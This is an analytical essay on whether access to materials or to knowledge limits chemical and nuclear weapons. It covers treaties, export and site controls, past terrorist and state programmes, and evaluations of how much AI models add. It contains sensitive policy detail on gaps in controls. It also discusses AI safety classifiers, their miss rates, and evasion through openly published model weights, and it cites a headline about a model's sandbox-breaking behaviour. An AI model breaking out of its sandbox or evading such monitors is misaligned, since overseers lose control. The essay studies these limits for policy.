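The main treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes, as reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and military uses unconnected with chemical weapons. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine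 that would be a chemical weapon if used in a bomb.

The criterion covers a new molecule from the day somebody makes it for a weapon. But inspectors can't tell what a chemical is for by looking at it, so the Convention adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and where the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a chemical weapon is prohibited even if its contents are unlisted.

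| Category | What it covers | When routine inspections begin |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their closest precursors, with little or no peaceful use | At any declared production site; a state may hold 1 tonne at most |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some civilian use, mostly in modest amounts | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 200 tonnes a year |
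| Other plants | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year |

The thresholds in the last three rows come from NACWC, which says they are generally ten times the amounts at which a plant must file a declaration. The fourth row covers plants that make ordinary organic chemicals because they may have the equipment to make more dangerous ones.

The threshold for routine inspection of a Schedule 3 plant is 200 tonnes, which is 25,000 times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as significant. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because a chemical attack on an army takes far more material than a nuclear explosive does. Members of the Convention have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and a state rebuilding a stockpile of that kind would find it hard to stay under the thresholds. But the amounts needed for a single terrorist attack are far below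 nearly all of them. The inspections are designed to detect military programmes rather than to stop terrorists.

The number of inspections is also small. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* of November 2026, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero welcomed a budget that restores industry inspections to 241 a year worldwide. Members can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a background paper for student delegates, lists challenge inspections among the OPCW's main tools.

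### Export lists and catch-all controls

Export controls on precursors are older than the Convention. Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and had bought much of what it needed to make them through ordinary trade. In response, Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission founded the Australia Group in 1985, as the Group's secretariat explains in the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The members agree on common lists of goods that need an export licence.

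The Australia Group's control lists cover more than the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) includes some chemicals that are on none of the schedules. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) extends licensing to manufacturing facilities and equipment, technology and software. The Convention's own trade rules apply only to scheduled chemicals, according to the WTO.

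The Australia Group (2026) has 42 countries and the European Union as members, and many other countries copy its lists. It is not based on a treaty, and each government decides each licence itself, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, notes that members are expected to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapons programme. Non-members have been slow to adhere formally. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. China, the largest chemical producer, is not a member, but it licenses exports of many of the same chemicals under its own law.

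Because no list is complete, many governments add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects they will be used for weapons. In principle this covers whatever the lists omit, much as the general purpose criterion does in the Convention. But it works only if somebody becomes suspicious, and a buyer with a plausible business, or a front company that appears to have one, gives the seller little reason for suspicion.

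Coverage is uneven even for listed chemicals. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group renewed its call for all countries to strictly control exports of chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical. Armies used chloropicrin as a choking agent in the First World War, and farmers now use it to fumigate soil. The renewed call suggests that some countries still do not control it strictly.

### Rules on sale and site security

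Export licences do not stop someone from buying or stealing a chemical within the country where it is held. Domestic rules have to do that, and the most important one in the United States has lapsed.

From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required American sites to report if they held more than set amounts of certain chemicals. The rule covered about 300 chemicals, including chlorine, according to *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*, from the National Association of Manufacturers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, then classified about 3,200 of some 45,000 sites as high-risk. These sites had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were meant to check them every two years.

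Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 and, more than three years later, has not restored it. According to CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, the agency can no longer inspect sites, require them to report their chemicals, or enforce their security plans. The fullest account of the consequences is *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

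CISA officials and chemical companies told GAO's auditors that the loss of staff screening was the worst effect of ending the programme. When it ended, the programme was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and this screening cost about $500,000 a year. Companies can run ordinary background checks but have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary screening. CISA disagreed, citing privacy problems and uncertainty about how large such a scheme would be.

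CISA still offers voluntary advice, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025. The agency has not assessed how much the end of CFATS weakened security. Companies have their own reasons to keep thieves out, so security may have declined less than the lapsed requirements suggest. But the government no longer collects the information that would show which sites have lowered their standards.

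European Union Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. It covers ingredients of home-made explosives, so it helps against chemical weapons only where the same substances can be used to make both, or where sellers trained to spot suspicious orders for explosives ingredients also notice suspicious orders for chemical weapons precursors.

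### Why the limit is looser than the nuclear one

A government that tried to account for precursors as closely as the IAEA accounts for plutonium would have to audit much of the economy. According to Homeland Security figures in the GAO report, chemicals help to make 96 per cent of American manufactured goods, and more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk ones. The OPCW's 241 yearly inspections have to cover the whole world's industry. Most of those 45,000 American sites do nothing that must be declared under the Convention, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest how little of the chemical industry international inspectors see.

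Some toxic chemicals can also be obtained without precursors, because industry already makes and ships them in finished form. The best-known example is chlorine, which is used to purify water and was the first gas to kill on a large scale in the First World War. It is not listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first premise of the materials argument, that a builder needs scarce materials, is false for such chemicals.

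An attacker does not have to remove the chemicals from the site. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 with no weapon involved. Homeland Security officials estimate that the effects of an attack on an American site could range from deaths within the facility to an impact equivalent to a nuclear explosion. GAO repeats the upper estimate without a supporting calculation. Guards, safety systems and staff screening limit this danger, as they do for sabotage of a reactor, and the scarcity of the chemical does not affect it.

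The lists are finite and slow to change. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that the Convention's members first amended the schedules in 2019, which was 22 years after the treaty took effect. They acted after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018 with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the schedules had not covered. The general purpose criterion already banned that use. But inspectors and customs officers work from lists, so they may miss an unlisted route or molecule, which software may now help to find.

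### What remains hard

Someone who obtains the ingredients still faces major obstacles to causing mass casualties. One is the quantity needed, because open air dilutes any gas. If a cloud doubles in height, width and depth, its concentration falls to an eighth. An amount that would be deadly in a closed room may do little in a street. Larger purchases are also more likely to attract attention from suppliers or police, so controls that miss a small order may catch a big one.

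The agent then has to be pure enough to work and stable enough to store. The people who make it have to survive the work and prevent leaks that neighbours would report. They also have to spread it where people will breathe or touch it, at the right time and in whatever weather occurs. State programmes spent years and large budgets on these problems. Most of them lower K, the chance of turning the material into a working weapon, or D, the chance of delivering it. Material controls affect these problems only indirectly, by forcing a group to use poorer ingredients or work in smaller batches.

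Two non-state groups have gone further than any others with chemical weapons, and neither failed because it could not get chemicals.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had almost everything that writers on terrorism say a group would need. It had thousands of followers, trained chemists, its own buildings, and wealth estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought chemicals through front companies. The most detailed account of the sect's weapons programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws on extensive interviews with members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

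The Aum Shinrikyo sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that the sect's botulinum toxin proved harmless and that its release of anthrax in 1993 injured nobody. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, and on 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground. According to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the Tokyo attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

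These attacks were terrible, but they fell far short of the war-scale killing the sect wanted. The sect spent about five years and a great deal of money on the work, and the attacks killed some twenty people. Danzig and colleagues devoted much of their 2012 second edition to the difficulties the sect had in making its agents. Accounts of the Tokyo attack generally attribute the low death toll to impure agent, crude dispersal, and haste, because the sect expected a police raid. The sect lacked reliable production, an effective way to spread the agent, and finally time.

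At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He may well be right that chemical weapons are easier to make than biological ones. But Aum's chemists were appropriately trained, and following the recipe gave them only a few small successes. His remark applies better to making a small batch than to making a large, dependable supply, which is a different task.

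The Aum case is less useful as a test of today's controls, because it cannot show how much harder they have made it to buy the chemicals. In 1995 the Convention was not yet in force, and Japan had few rules against what the sect was doing. The Japanese parliament banned the manufacture and possession of sarin within weeks of the attack. A group that tried to buy the same chemicals in the same amounts today would probably face more questions. The case therefore shows what a rich group could do when material was easy to get, and even then Aum did not get very far.

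### Islamic State

Islamic State captured what it needed, so it did not have to deceive suppliers. When it took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it occupied the university and seized laboratories, specialised equipment and stores of chemicals, which its scientific experts then used to build a weapons programme. This account comes from *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a factsheet by UNITAD, the United Nations team that gathered evidence of the group's crimes.

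The investigators found that Islamic State developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into weapons. It tested some on prisoners. On 8 March 2016 it fired at least 27 rockets containing sulphur mustard, a blistering agent on Schedule 1, at the town of Taza Khurmatu. Two children died and thousands of people sought medical treatment. UNITAD believes the group may have used sulphur mustard or chlorine at least 12 more times in Iraq between 2014 and 2017. The authorities may also have stopped four attempts to attack Baghdad in the summer of 2016. The American Society of International Law reported that the team had identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks by December 2021.

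The group also used mustard in Syria. In February 2024, OPCW investigators concluded that it had attacked the town of Marea in September 2015. This was the first time the OPCW had directly attributed a chemical attack in Syria to a non-state actor, according to *OPCW Probe Implicates ISIL in 2015 Chemical Attack on Syria* (2024) from IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

Islamic State's chemical weapons programme achieved little as a means of killing, even though the group had territory, laboratories, money and staff, and came closer to the position of a government than any other terrorist group has. The attack on Taza Khurmatu used 27 rockets and killed two people, and ordinary explosives in as many rockets could easily have killed more. The lasting injuries and the terror also matter, and the group's leaders valued them enough to pay fighters for using chemical weapons.

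Islamic State seems to have struggled most with turning chemicals into weapons, and six of its eight candidates did not get past that step. UNITAD does not publish the reasons. A lack of materials may have contributed, since the group is not known to have made a nerve agent and the precursors for those agents are more strictly controlled. But a shortage of skill or air attacks on its facilities would produce the same result. The case does show that precursor controls depend on a working government. Once a group holds a city, those controls no longer restrict its access to the chemicals in the city's universities, factories and waterworks.

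### Syria's hidden weapons

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. This was a major achievement in disarmament, but it covered only declared weapons, and a government can leave a lot out of its declaration, as Syria did.

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The government of Bashar al-Assad, which most Western governments blamed for the attack, then declared its programme and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed in 2014 and all 27 declared production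 facilities have been destroyed.

The OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete. Over twelve years its staff raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access and documents, and they learned that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of chemical munitions, such as aerial bombs and rockets, and separately some chemicals and equipment. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' report of a Security Council meeting.

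In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a nerve agent precursor, empty munitions, two storage sites and another facility, according to Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* (2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. In late November, a Syrian delegation in The Hague was still asking for a timetable to complete the work, Arab News reported.

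Russia, Assad's ally, had long dismissed doubts about his declaration. In January 2026 its delegate accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on false witnesses, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. That accusation is harder to defend now that Syria's own government has helped inspectors find the weapons and has declared more of the programme.

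The inspectors worked out from samples, interviews and paperwork that Assad was hiding something, and said so for years, but they could not find it until his government fell. For a state under suspicion, then, inspections under the Convention provided a warning but did not locate the weapons. Inspectors have a similar problem with Iran's uranium, since they know that they cannot account for some material and cannot go and look for it. But they at least have a figure for what is missing, whereas nobody had a reliable total for Syria's chemicals to compare with its declaration.

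Old stocks also create a risk, because anyone who finds a weapon needs no precursors. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site that the authorities had reported to the OPCW. The risk falls somewhat as the agents decay. Inspectors who sampled corroded, buried barrels found a warfare agent and its decay product, a sign that some of the contents had broken down.

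### Russia and the limits of control over a state

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, the largest in the world, in September 2017, and OPCW inspectors verified the work. The Salisbury poisoning happened less than six months later. Britain blames Russia for that attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, and for the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok in 2020. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, also calls it highly likely that Russia used the toxin epibatidine on Navalny in 2024. Russia denies all of these accusations.

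If Britain is right, precursor controls had no effect, as one would expect. An assassination takes a tiny amount of agent, which a state laboratory can make from its own supplies. That amount is too small to reach the inspection thresholds, and export controls do not constrain a country with a large chemical industry. The prospect of exposure and punishment might restrain such a state.

Three successive OPCW reports confirmed the presence of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to the Australia Group. The Convention allows police to use these agents but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare, so every government may lawfully own them. Controlling the material therefore cannot prevent the violation, which lies entirely in how the agents are used. The reports did not name who was responsible. Britain says that Ukraine's own investigation, published in November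 2026, shows it was Russia, and wants the OPCW to make its own attribution. Russia is also alleged to have used chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical with a legal civilian market, and inspections are no better able to prevent its misuse.

### How the limit changes with scale

In the nuclear argument, M, the chance of obtaining the material, could be a single low number, but for chemical weapons it depends on which chemical a builder wants and how much.

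For a small attack with an industrial chemical, M is close to one. Suppose, again with invented values, that a lone attacker has M = 0.9, K = 0.1 and D = 0.5, for a total chance of 0.045. Perfect access to material would raise that only to 0.05, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 0.45. This reverses the nuclear example, in which access mattered more than knowledge. People who say that AI adds little because materials are the main constraint therefore have a weak argument here, and would have to argue instead that AI cannot supply the missing skill.

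Nerve agents are harder for a small group to make. Their closest precursors are scheduled and have limited markets, and suppliers recognise them, so a buyer without a business reason stands out. The controls lower M more through licences and sellers' suspicions than through inspections. Someone who could make the agent from unlisted materials would avoid much of this barrier, but would still have to handle and spread a substance that could kill them.

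Controls are more effective against an organised group without territory when the planned attack is larger. Killing thousands of people in the open would take large purchases, a production site and months of work, and each gives the authorities another chance to notice. In the 31 years since the Tokyo attack, no group outside a war zone has carried out a chemical attack as large. Tighter controls may be part of the reason, but so may the ready supply of guns and explosives, which kill more reliably and are easier to use. The historical record doesn't allow the two effects to be separated.

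A state with its own chemical industry escapes precursor controls. So does a group that captures a city with chemical works, for as long as it holds the city. A poorer state that has to import its precursors is more exposed, as Iraq was in the 1980s. Export licences and inspections together are most useful against such a state when it is trying to build a military stockpile.

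## How much knowledge still limits, and what AI adds to it

Where material is easy to get, the claim that AI adds little rests on arguments about knowledge. Some people argue that the knowledge is already public, so AI adds nothing. Others argue that builders lack tacit knowledge, which AI cannot teach. Both arguments can be right only if designing a weapon is easy and making it is hard.

### The Nth Country Experiment

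The best-known evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design comes from the 1960s, when American officials worried about how many countries would follow the first few nuclear powers. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, tested how hard it would be for the next country (the "Nth") to design one. In 1964 it asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon. Both had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden, another young physicist, later replaced Pipkorn.

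The laboratory asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified sources. They read the open literature and did their own calculations. To test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and experienced weapons scientists worked out what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The government later released the laboratory's summary report with much of the text removed.

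The experiment's premise was that the country already had its fissile material, so it skipped the step at which most builders are thought to fail. The work was also done only on paper, so nobody made a part, assembled anything or managed a secret workforce. The physicists had help that a real team would lack, since every answer from the weapons scientists replaced a test that the team would have had to build, run and interpret correctly.

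K, the chance of turning material into a working weapon, is the chance of a sound design multiplied by the chance of building it properly. Suppose, with invented values, that two physicists have a 0.9 chance of a sound design and a 0.2 chance of building it properly, so K is 0.18. Perfect design advice would raise K only to 0.2, while perfect help with building would raise it to 0.9. People with no physics might have a 0.1 chance of a sound design, and an AI system that brought them up to the physicists' level would multiply their K by nine. So the experiment supports the view that AI adds little to design, but only for groups that already include people like Dobson and Selden.

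### Skill that can be lost

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that written knowledge is not enough to design nuclear weapons. They argued that designers also rely on judgement, which they acquire by working beside people who already have it, and which documents and computer programs do not preserve. If experienced designers left without training successors, much of this knowledge would be lost, and a country that later wanted the weapon would have to reinvent part of it instead of copying it. In their view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in this limited sense, and a ban on testing might begin the process even without disarmament.

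They drew on designers' recollections and on the history of the early programmes. If explicit knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the American one. Most were not, even though the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. This comparison is hard to interpret, because those countries also had to produce fissile material and couldn't test a bomb until they had enough of it, however skilled their designers were.

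A more direct example of this loss comes from the United States. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, needed a classified material that its plants had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it, because it had kept few records and nearly all the staff with the expertise had left. The NNSA relearned the process, but late and over budget.

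All this concerns weapons that an army expects to be reliable and safe to store for decades. A group that wanted one crude device would need less of this skill, but probably some. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were trained and still never achieved dependable production.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compared people with documents as sources of knowledge, and a language model differs somewhat from both. It can answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed part, which is some of what an experienced colleague does. But it cannot guide a user's hands, and it has only the information the user thinks to report. The main disagreement about tacit knowledge is now over how much of the gap between documents and people a language model closes.

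### Whether skill can be put into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may have created a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make the explosive for a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They use this case and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses to identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and they argue that language models can describe those requirements in words.

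They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. But a novice may not manage to follow accurate instructions. The Norwegian did, and he is only one case. Nobody knows how many people attempted something similar and gave up or hurt themselves.

In both his case and the virus example, M, the chance of obtaining the material, was already close to one. He bought his ingredients from commercial suppliers, before the European Union restricted the sale of explosives ingredients to the public. Norway's official inquiry found that customs had passed his name to the security service over one small foreign purchase, and the service did not act on it before the attack. The virus example starts from synthetic DNA, which people can order.

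The paper undermines confidence in skill as a second barrier once the materials are within reach. That matters much more for chemical weapons than for a nuclear explosive, where the material barrier comes first and is far higher. Even for chemical weapons, a conventional bomb is an imperfect comparison, because it does its damage where it stands, while a toxic agent has to reach people through the air. Dispersal was one of the things that went wrong in Tokyo.

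### What specialists expected in 2025

Because measurements are scarce, much of the debate relies on expert opinion. Bajema and Zarka's study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, published in September 2025, is probably the largest effort to gather such opinion on all three types of weapon. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded it. Over a year, the team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, ran a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop, all focused on the next five to ten years. Most core questions on nuclear weapons had 20 to 42 respondents, and most on chemical weapons had 17 to 34.

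The respondents concluded that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to give the most help to actors who already have expertise and resources, and little to novices. Several interviewees said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

The basic science of nuclear weapons is well documented in public, but the details that matter for design are classified, so a public model has had little chance to learn them. A nuclear-armed state could train a model on its own secret records, but it would need the help least. Chemical data are easier to get. For chemical weapons, the experts thought AI would most help people with some background in chemistry, who could tell a sensible answer from a dangerous mistake.

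The verdict is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which the novice had the most to gain. A novice with K at 0.01 has room for a hundredfold improvement, but the experts doubted that AI would deliver much of it.

The survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. If 12 of 17 chemical respondents agree with a statement, the share among all similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 90 per cent. That range assumes a random sample, but the researchers deliberately sought people who advise or support governments, mostly from the United States and allied countries. The published overview also reports most results as "most agreed" or "strong consensus", so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from a wide one.

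More importantly, these opinions are about systems that newer ones have since overtaken. Some of the experts' reasons, such as models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, depend on how good the models are. Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly, and they suggest in one table that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could help overcome the tacit knowledge barrier on which the verdict largely rests.

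### What Anthropic now assumes about its models

Developers have since become more worried about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, uses two capability levels. CB-1 covers making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers making novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2.

In an outside review of Anthropic's finding on an earlier model, MCNAIR explains that CB-1 means the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. That comes close to calling the model an equaliser. The word "obtain" also extends the concern from knowledge to materials.

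But a company can treat a model as dangerous without having shown that it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the same month, says that tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed they could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Tests of current models can no longer rule out such help, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution. If the help is real, and if it extends to chemistry, then the premise that knowledge is no longer scarce is wrong for people with only basic training.

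Expert knowledge still seems to be scarce, and AI has not replaced it. Anthropic did not apply the CB-2 finding to Opus 5.5 because it shares several weaknesses with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, that limit how far it can substitute for scarce human experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the same decision for the model that Anthropic released in November, and quotes the results of its trials with expert teams. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The Vienna respondents roughly predicted this result, in which experts work much faster but still don't produce plans that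 graders think would work.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say what result would have changed the decision. thezvi complains about this, and MCNAIR calls for independent assessments and new CB-2 tests. According to MCNAIR, the latest automated CB-2 test dates from May 2026 and covers RNA design, which is biology. In August, Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), so earlier and later findings may not be comparable.

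The safeguards also distinguish known weapons from novel ones. The threat report describes two scientists who used Claude to redesign toxins for state-supported research. Anthropic does not allege that they meant harm. Its biological classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended. Toxins also fall between the biological and chemical domains, since they come from living things but act as chemicals, and some are on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

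### Testing nuclear knowledge behind classification

Anthropic's CB levels do not cover nuclear weapons, and OpenAI has not set a threshold for them either. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability together, with levels that trigger safeguards, but puts nuclear and radiological risk among its "research categories", which OpenAI studies without such levels. This choice would make sense if material is the real limit on nuclear weapons, but also if OpenAI had no good way to test for nuclear capability.

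American law makes it difficult to test what AI models know about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design and manufacture of these weapons, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. A company would need this information to mark a model's answers, but it may not lawfully hold it. OpenAI tested the nuclear knowledge of its o1 model with unclassified material only, and wrote in the model's 2024 system card that a comprehensive assessment would require collaboration with the Department of Energy.

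Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published what the models could do. The public knows that competent people ran the right kind of test but not what they found, so the test gives little reason for either alarm or reassurance.

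After a year of this, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, which meant it did not have to show the government its users' data. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign.

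The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of the classifier's reliability, because the test appears to have included few benign conversations. Overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent and all the errors were misses, which implies that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it was about 300, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 per cent of benign conversations could still flag none of those 80.

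In real use nearly all conversations about nuclear matters are harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If one in a thousand were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Anthropic did see false alarms once the classifier was running, for example when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified those as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was there.

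None of this measures how much a model would help a weapons designer, because the classifier sorts conversations by topic and apparent purpose. The classifier also protects only the service where the company runs it, so anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights can use it unmonitored.

### Why biology stands in for chemistry

Secrecy is less of a problem in chemistry, but developers have examined chemistry less closely than biology. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article by osint4cbrne, describes how OpenAI groups chemistry and biology into one category and uses biological tests to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level. One reason is that some pathogens spread from person to person, so the worst biological attack could be far larger than the worst chemical one, and a company with limited time tests for the larger danger first. Another is that many of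 the underlying abilities overlap, such as reading the scientific literature or working out why an experiment failed.

Substituting a biological test for a chemical one stops working when models improve faster in one field than in the other. A developer that watches only the biological score could then miss a rise in chemical ability. The two kinds of weapon also differ in their materials, their suppliers and the signs of production that might expose a builder. A biological test is therefore weak evidence of whether AI could help someone get past precursor controls. osint4cbrne makes these points well. It also claims that the OPCW's March 2026 report on AI acknowledges the gap, but this looks doubtful because the supporting footnote cites commentary from November 2025.

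The safeguards also emphasize biology. Anthropic's system card refers to "expanded biological safeguards" for a model with both chemical and biological capabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of the November model blocks most biology research and that life scientists can apply for fuller access. It mentions no equivalent for chemists. The biological safeguards may well include chemical ones, but outsiders cannot judge those separately.

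The most widely used test of chemical knowledge, WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to indicate hazardous knowledge, with 408 on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Human experts score 43.3 per cent on the chemistry questions, according to a 2025 risk framework that uses that score as its warning line. The line is not high, since guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. ChemSafetyBench has more than 30,000 prompts on the properties of chemicals, their legality and how to make them. SOSBench includes chemistry among six hazardous subjects.

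All of these test a model's recall, reasoning or refusals, rather than whether its help gets a person any further in a laboratory or any closer to the materials. A high score is compatible with large uplift, or with none if the same facts are in textbooks.

The British government's AI Security Institute has some of the better evidence, because it writes its own test questions and keeps them private, so models cannot have memorised the answers. In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models had since passed the expert baseline by up to 60 per cent. A novice with a model can therefore consult a source with more explicit knowledge than most chemists have, but may lack the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

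The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also says that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold these novices back. This assessment is much less confident than the Frontier Model Forum's statement a month earlier, but that statement was about nuclear weapons.

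### The nearest physical test

The obvious way to test how much AI adds is to compare how well novices do laboratory work with and without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that did this for biology. Its 153 participants attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

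Among participants with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. Novices start from a low enough success rate to leave room for a very large uplift, but the trial makes one unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025 and people who had a few weeks to learn.

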